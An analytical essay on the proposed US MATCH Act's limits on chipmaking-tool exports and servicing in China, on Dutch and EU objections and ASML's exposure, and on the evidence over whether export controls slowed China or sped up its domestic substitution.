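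Under the April House bill, nothing would change for the engineer until the deadline passed. If any supplier country had not complied by then, the engineer would need an American licence, because the scanner contains chips made with American technology and stands in a SMIC building. Officials would refuse the licence. The engineer's nationality, the origin of the parts, the age of the scanner and the type of chip would no longer matter. If the Netherlands had adopted equivalent controls, the Dutch government would also refuse permission. Under the softer text, the engineer would still need a licence but might get one.

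Changing the facts shows where the April House bill would stop:

| Change to the example | US licence needed now? | After the deadline, under the April House bill |
|---|---|---|
| The fab belongs to an unlisted Chinese company and makes only older chips | No | Probably needed and refused, because the ban on immersion scanners includes servicing |
| The same fab has a dry DUV scanner, which prints without the film of water | No | Not needed, unless officials add dry scanners to the list |
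| The fab is Samsung's existing plant in Xi'an | No | Not needed |
| The engineer has left ASML and works for SMIC | No, if no American technology is involved | Needed on paper |

The last case would be very hard to enforce. The bill would require a licence for "all servicing" at a listed fab, which, read literally, includes work by SMIC's own technicians. Washington can threaten ASML with penalties and the loss of American parts, but it has little leverage over a former employee who lives in Shanghai.

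The bill would not cover help unrelated to servicing equipment. A Taiwanese manager could still join SMIC to run process development, as Liang Mong-song did in 2017. A Korean engineer could still tell a Chinese memory maker the order of steps for processing a wafer, subject to Korean law. The bill would therefore restrict toolmakers' know-how much more than chipmakers'.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that the current rules leave gaps and treat American companies unfairly. FDD Action complains that US toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and that Beijing uses front companies to get around restrictions on particular entities. A countrywide ban would make it pointless to order a scanner through an unlisted company. The idea has support in both parties, and the Senate sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In August three conservative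 groups, including American Compass, urged House leaders to keep the chip bills in the final defence bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

The argument that current controls have gaps is strong, given the shipments that reached SMIC's listed subsidiaries and the service that allied engineers still provide at advanced fabs. Equal treatment is a good argument for restricting etching and deposition tools, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. If only the Americans have to leave a Chinese fab, Tokyo Electron can take their orders and the fab loses little. The argument does not work for immersion scanners, which no American company makes. Banning their sale would take sales from ASML and Nikon without removing any American disadvantage. American toolmakers might lose some orders too, because a fab that cannot get scanners needs fewer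 etchers.

### Who decides what the Netherlands exports

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", Xinhua reported. He wanted Congress to take the MATCH Act out of the defence bill and planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Earlier in November, his government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

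Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that Europe's controls work and that there is no leakage. He may be right that companies obey European rules, but the United States complains that those rules allow too much.

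The sponsors can reply that the bill starts with diplomacy, since the Senate text describes an agreement as the best route and directs officials to consider positive incentives. But the bill fixes the result in advance by requiring an ally's controls to have the "same practical effect" as the American ones. The deadline is also short. After the United States issued its rules in October 2022, the Dutch took 11 months to require export licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners and 23 months to extend the requirement to two older models.

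Washington has a more conventional claim to jurisdiction over American components than over Dutch engineers. Few would dispute its right to control exports from California, and ASML would struggle to quickly replace the light sources Cymer makes there. Gigaphoton's lasers would not be a safe alternative, because the bill would put Japan under the same pressure. ASML could therefore have to comply even if the Dutch won the argument about jurisdiction.

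### What ASML could lose

In October 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, assuming the bill would bar the company from selling or servicing machines in China. In December, IO+ reported that Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue. At that share, $9 billion would cover all of ASML's Chinese sales unless its total annual revenue exceeded $45 billion.

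The estimate is probably an upper limit on what ASML would lose, because the company could keep supplying existing foreign-owned fabs and perhaps sell dry scanners to Chinese companies that the bill does not cover. It might also sell some of the banned scanners elsewhere, and the softer text could leave it some service income. But the estimate covers only ASML. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose sales, and Zeiss warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on European companies.

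Boero (2026) reported on 9 December, in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act*, that ASML had publicly opposed the bill. The company fears knock-on effects across the chip industry.

### Retaliation and Chinese substitutes

Beijing condemned the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could retaliate by withholding rare-earth magnets, as it did before the 2025 deal on chip-design software. China has a reason to spare ASML for now because Chinese fabs need the company's parts and engineers, but a complete ban would remove that reason.

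ASML also argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, as 快科技 reported in November, citing DIGITIMES. This argument clearly serves ASML's interests, but the mechanism is real. Fabs that could no longer buy from ASML would have to test Chinese machines and help fix them, which would give Chinese scanner makers the factory data they lack.

The bill's ban on supplying Chinese toolmakers is a partial answer, because Chinese scanner makers would gain customers but have more trouble getting foreign lenses and other parts. However, second-hand parts would probably keep circulating, and Huawei was already backing domestic suppliers. The ban would therefore probably strengthen an existing effort, while leaving Chinese fabs with fewer good scanners in the meantime.

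The April bills put immersion scanners on a fixed list, so officials could not remove them even if China began making comparable machines in volume. If UBS is right that this will happen within two to five years, the ban could cost ASML sales without holding Chinese fabs back much.

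## China's chip output, and the dispute over what the controls achieve

Supporters of the MATCH Act think the existing controls have worked but leave too many gaps. Many opponents think the controls have pushed China to do without foreign suppliers. Both sides have evidence. In 2026 Chinese fabs had more capacity for advanced chips than ever and bought more of their machines at home, but they were still well behind TSMC and relied on imported scanners.

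Some of the disagreement comes from treating separate achievements as one. A working chip proves that a fab can complete every step at least once. To produce in volume at a profit, the fab has to get enough working chips from each wafer, month after month, to cover its costs at a price customers will pay. To be independent of foreign tools, it would have to keep running and replace worn-out machines without any foreign supplier.

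Becoming more independent by switching to domestic machines can reduce chip output. In the simplified yield model, moving 100 of the 600 steps from machines that succeed 99.99% of the time to new domestic ones that succeed 99.5% of the time cuts the yield from about 94% to about 58%.

### Advanced logic chips

SMIC does not publish its capacity at 7 nanometres, so outsiders estimate it, partly from the scanners it has bought. An early 2026 essay in American Affairs estimated that SMIC had enough scanners to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month at two fabs in Shanghai, and that one fab had probably reached its share of 35,000 a month in 2025. The essay's forecast of almost 100,000 a month by the end of 2026 also includes new capacity at Hua Hong and Huawei, though Hua Hong's small line was still unproven in early December.

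The essay also cites the analyst TP Huang, who assumes 100,000 wafers a year with 30 good chips on each, or three million AI chips. That is about 8,300 wafers a month, much less than the capacity forecast, and it would leave the rest of SMIC's advanced capacity for phone processors and other chips. About 90 chips of 600 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so 30 good ones would mean a yield of about a third.

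David Feith, who favours strong controls, gives a much lower estimate in work published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He puts Huawei's 2026 production of AI chips at the equivalent, in performance, of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 processors, against the equivalent of roughly 6.89 million on the American side.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. According to McGuire, China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of the best American one in late 2025. At that ratio, three million Chinese chips would equal 600,000 B300s, almost four times Feith's upper figure. Huang's estimate, which the essay treats as an upper bound, is higher partly because it covers smaller designers as well as Huawei. But even 600,000 B300s is less than a tenth of the American figure.

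McGuire expects Huawei's best chip to have 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's best by the end of 2027. His estimate compares individual chips planned in the two companies' published roadmaps. Huawei can make up some of the difference by connecting more chips, but this uses more electricity.

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). That is probably four and a half to five times the capacity of SMIC's first advanced fab, whose technology is two generations older. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) describes a further expansion, which was still a projection in August 2026.

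Public evidence on SMIC's yields is limited. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reports that yields are getting worse as the company moves to quadruple patterning, but gives no figure.

SMIC's profits do not settle the dispute either, because the reported figures cover the whole company, not just its advanced chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue rose 36.1% from a year earlier, net profit almost tripled to $479.2 million and the company used 93.7% of its capacity. Third-quarter revenue reached $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the unexpectedly strong demand that quarter was for AI-related products such as power chips, specialty memory and controllers. Such chips generally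 do not need a 7-nanometre process.

A shortage can also let a foundry profit from chips that would lose money in an open market. Several Chinese AI chip designers are barred from using TSMC, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described competition for SMIC's production. SMIC's 7-nanometre line may therefore be profitable at yields that would make a foundry with competitors unprofitable.

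### DRAM and HBM

CXMT has 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, so it can sell ordinary memory in volume, though revenue share depends on prices as well as output. Its HBM production is much less certain. American Affairs expected CXMT's HBM output in 2026 to be mostly HBM2 and HBM2E, with a limited amount of the newer HBM3. It did not expect competitive volumes of HBM3E, the generation after that. CXMT reportedly planned to start mass-producing HBM3 that year. YMTC was only starting to work on DRAM.

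The generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters because an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. An HBM2E stack moves about 460 gigabytes a second, compared with 819 for HBM3 and about 1,200 for HBM3E. A processor using HBM2E would need more than twice as many stacks to match the memory speed of one using HBM3E.

Memory could therefore limit China's production of AI chips even if SMIC had wafers to spare. If three million processors each used four stacks of eight DRAM dies, they would need 96 million working dies, not counting any lost in stacking.

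### Imported and Chinese machines

Chinese firms bought more than $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the House Select Committee investigation described in California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*. The purchases were legal, and state-owned companies accounted for $26.2 billion of the total. Most of the $38 billion probably went to the five largest foreign toolmakers, since McGuire's separate figures for their sales in China that year add up to at least $37 billion.

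Estimates of how much equipment China buys from its own toolmakers vary widely. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives the highest recent estimates. *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, gives a much lower one.

| Year | Domestic share | Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14% | McGuire | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market |
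| 2024 | 13.6% | Foreign Policy In Focus | Self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | 25% | CSIS | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market |
| 2025 | 35% | CSIS | The same |
| 2028 | 50% | American Affairs | Forecast of the share of domestic tools that any new fab could run on |

The two figures for 2024 cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. If foreign suppliers sold $38 billion of machines, a domestic share of 13.6% implies that Chinese suppliers sold about $6 billion, and a share of 25% implies almost $13 billion. The sources may define equipment differently, or one figure may cover only purchases by Chinese-owned fabs.

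Any such share also averages very different machines. CSIS puts the domestic share of etching and thin-film deposition equipment at 40%, and reports that the Chinese toolmaker Naura supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. CSIS thinks the recent gains probably come mostly from older processes. TrendForce analysts quoted by Electronics360 say lithography is still the main bottleneck. A fab cannot make chips without lithography scanners, even if it buys 95% of its equipment domestically.

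### The case that controls slowed China

McGuire argues that the controls are the biggest single constraint on Chinese chipmaking. By his count, SMIC was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in 2025. He puts the gap at five generations when measured at the most advanced node where China has enough capacity.

SMIC's lag in years gives some support to his view. SMIC reached 14 nanometres in 2019, about four years after Samsung and Intel. In 2022 a customer was selling SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chip, four years after TSMC's. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared at the end of 2025 and still falls short of the 5-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2020. The lag held fairly steady until SMIC reached the point where its competitors had switched to EUV, and then it grew.

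This argument assumes that without the ban, SMIC would have bought EUV machines and learned to use them at about the pace of its recent progress. It might not have, since it progressed slowly even when it faced few restrictions on its equipment. In 2017, nine years after its first working 45-nanometre chips, its most advanced process was still 28 nanometres. TSMC also needed years of close work with ASML to make EUV productive. The ban probably explains most of the extra delay, but some of it might have happened anyway.

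Other evidence for a slowdown is weaker. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". But the main controls came in October of that year, so they could have affected only the last few months. Shanghai, where SMIC has its headquarters, had also spent much of that spring in lockdown.

Feith points out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their AI ambitions. Their statements are useful evidence because they come from chip customers and contradict the message in Chinese state media that the controls have failed. But the shortage reflects restrictions on buying AI chips as well as on making them, and a company short of chips has reason to stress the shortage to whoever allocates them.

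McGuire mainly criticizes gaps in the controls. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by half. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) also says that the bans slowed China, but argues that older machines are letting it narrow the gap in AI hardware. McGuire says that gap is widening. Both could be right, because Nvidia's lead over Huawei in performance per chip may be growing while China makes many more chips than before.

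Supporters also differ on how much a delay matters. FDD (2025) argues that raising China's costs gives the United States time to expand allied supply and deploy its own AI faster. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but doubts they can secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. Even a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary that calls the chip war a failure accepts that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced processes by several years.

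### The case that they sped up domestic substitution

An essay in American Affairs concludes that the strategy of targeting China's weak points has failed. It argues, much as ASML did in warning about a blockade, that the controls already in force gave Chinese fabs reason to try Chinese machines, because the fabs feared losing their foreign suppliers. An industry insider quoted in the essay calls the result the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". CXMT, which has been unable to buy American machines since January 2025, has become an important testing ground for Chinese toolmakers.

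CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls also had a political effect, helping to align Chinese companies and research organisations that had been less committed to replacing American technology. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* goes further, saying the controls helped convince Chinese firms and officials that self-sufficiency had become necessary.

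The controls may well have led Chinese fabs to buy domestic tools, which the government had failed to make them do. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a Chinese roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic products to basically replace imports in key industries by 2025. But Chinese toolmakers had just 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and Chinese-made chips met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against a target of 70%.

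How much the controls added to Chinese toolmakers' market share depends on which figures are right. McGuire reports that their share of the home market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14%. If it had kept doubling every three years, it would have reached about 22% in 2025. CSIS's figure of 35% is 13 percentage points higher, and the controls and other factors would have to account for the difference. But if the lower figure of 13.6% for 2024 is right, growth did not accelerate in the second full year after the October 2022 rules. The trend before 2023 is also an imperfect baseline, because SMIC was already on the Entity List.

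The pattern across machines fits poorly with a simple version of the argument. China's biggest gains are in tools for older chips, most of which American companies could still sell to it, and its smallest are in lithography, where the restrictions constrain it most. Chinese toolmakers have advanced where the engineering was easier, and buyers seem to have acted more from fear of future restrictions than because of present shortages. TrendForce told Electronics360 that Chinese authorities also now require new fabs to plan for a minimum share of domestic equipment before they can get a construction licence. Beijing might have imposed such quotas without the American rules, though probably later and against more resistance from the fabs.

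Chinese observers quoted by Ma in Global Times, a state newspaper, say that substitution is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The claim suits Beijing because it makes the controls look pointless. If true, it also weakens the American industry's case for relaxing them, since Chinese customers would not come back. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects US policy to end up somewhere between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, which would give Chinese fabs little reason to trust American supplies again.

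In an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, 82% of companies with delayed licence applications said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The survey covered more than chipmaking, and the companies want to keep selling, which gives them a reason to stress the competition. The figure also combines Chinese suppliers with those from other countries. If the supplier is Japanese, Washington could try to get Japan to match American rules, but it does not have that option with China.

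The industry also argues that lost sales reduce the money for research, a risk that CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* takes seriously. The three big American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, so the losses are hard to see in the totals so far. Toolmakers told CSIS researchers that their Chinese sales would have grown much faster if customers were not designing American equipment out of their fabs. That may be true, but it is another counterfactual claim, and the companies making it have money at stake.

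### A count of stock-market listings

In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* cited new Morgan Stanley data, via the South China Morning Post, as evidence for the substitution argument. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. It classed about one in five of the 2026 listings (21 companies) as working on technologies for which China depends on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Nineteen of the 21 had close ties to the chip supply chain.

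The count is good evidence that investors are putting money into these businesses, but not that the controls caused this or that the companies' products work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reports that Beijing was promoting listings of chip and AI companies at the time. A change in listing policy alone could raise chip companies' share of listings, even if no new ones were founded. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) attributes the listings to demand for AI computing.

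Companies also list many years after they are founded. CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the STAR Market in July 2026, according to Global Times' *CXMT releases IPO prospectus as China accelerates tech sector listings* (2026), but it was founded in 2016. TechRadar adds that China might not need American hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight, but a count of listings does not support that claim.

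### What the trade figures show

The most detailed quantitative evidence comes from Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service. They collected monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU and five Asian economies, using 32 customs codes for chips, equipment and materials. They then compared how exports of restricted products to China changed after each new American rule with how exports of other products, and exports to other countries, changed over the same months. In simplified form, their model is:

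log(expected exports) = β × (restricted product × China × after the rule) + other factors

The three bracketed terms are each 1 or 0, so β applies only when all three conditions hold. The other factors account for changes such as a general boom in Japanese equipment exports or a general fall in trade between Japan and China. The percentage effect is *e*^β − 1.

Equipment exports to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%. American chip exports to China fell by about 21%, but the 95% margin of error runs from roughly no change to a fall of almost 40%. The researchers found no significant change in American equipment exports.

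Bonnet and colleagues conclude that Chinese buyers turned to suppliers that the American rules did not restrict. That surely happened, but American equipment exports did not fall, which suggests that China was also buying more machines overall. The researchers partly tested this by allowing for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, which reduced the estimated rise from 66% to 37% (β = 0.313). Demand that had little to do with the American rules may therefore account for much of the original estimate.

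Stockpiling also complicates the study's findings. The data end in August 2024, a month before the Netherlands started requiring licences for two older immersion scanners, so they include the rush to buy before that deadline but not the period after it. Buyers hurrying to beat a series of deadlines would also produce the gradual build-up of the effect that the researchers take as a sign that supply relationships had changed for good. Customs codes do not separate advanced machines from older ones, and they record where a machine shipped from, not who owns the factory, so some of Singapore's exports could have come from American toolmakers' own plants.

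The researchers' evidence on production inside China is only descriptive. Data from TechInsights show that China's share of world chip output rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, and the researchers attribute the rise to fabs planned long before. The decision to build a fab that opens in 2023 is usually made at least two years earlier, so the October 2022 rules can hardly have caused it.

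Studies of individual companies, summarised by Bonnet and colleagues, suggest that Chinese companies find substitutes for American supplies. Crosignani and colleagues (2026) found that American suppliers often dropped Chinese customers targeted by export controls, and that those customers then rearranged their supply chains. The American suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs. Another study found that targeted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less so. But the United States often targeted companies because they were already strong, so they might have innovated faster than others anyway. More innovation also doesn't necessarily mean that a company's chip yields improved.

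### China without the controls

Nobody can observe what China's chip output would have been without the controls, and the main rival explanations for its growth also involve factors that would raise output. The state was already funding the industry before the October 2022 rules. China's national chip fund had about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. Its third phase, of about $47 billion, came after the rules and may be partly a response to them.

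SMIC's full fabs and higher prices are partly a result of a worldwide boom in demand for AI chips, which would have happened without the controls. TSMC, which can buy any machine it wants, also could not meet demand for its 3-nanometre chips in 2026, and observers expected it to raise prices by 15%. Restrictions on AI chips have still brought SMIC more customers, because they stop Chinese designers from using TSMC and keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but restrictions on machines have limited how many customers it can serve.

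Earlier transfers of know-how also make the effect of the controls harder to judge. Some of SMIC's and CXMT's later progress could look like a response to the controls but came from engineers finishing work they had started years before. TechInsights found SMIC's first 7-nanometre-class chip in July 2022, three months before the October rules, and by then the company had Liang's experience and imec's research. CXMT's first recipe, which two South Korean convictions link to Samsung, goes back to 2016.

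The effect of the controls is easiest to judge for EUV machines, because only one company sells them and no Chinese fab has one. Without the ban on selling them to China, SMIC would very probably be making better chips, and more of them per scanner. For etching and deposition tools, even the direction of the effect may change over time. A fab that buys a Chinese etcher because it fears losing access to Lam's may get a lower yield this year, but it will be harder to cut off in 2030.
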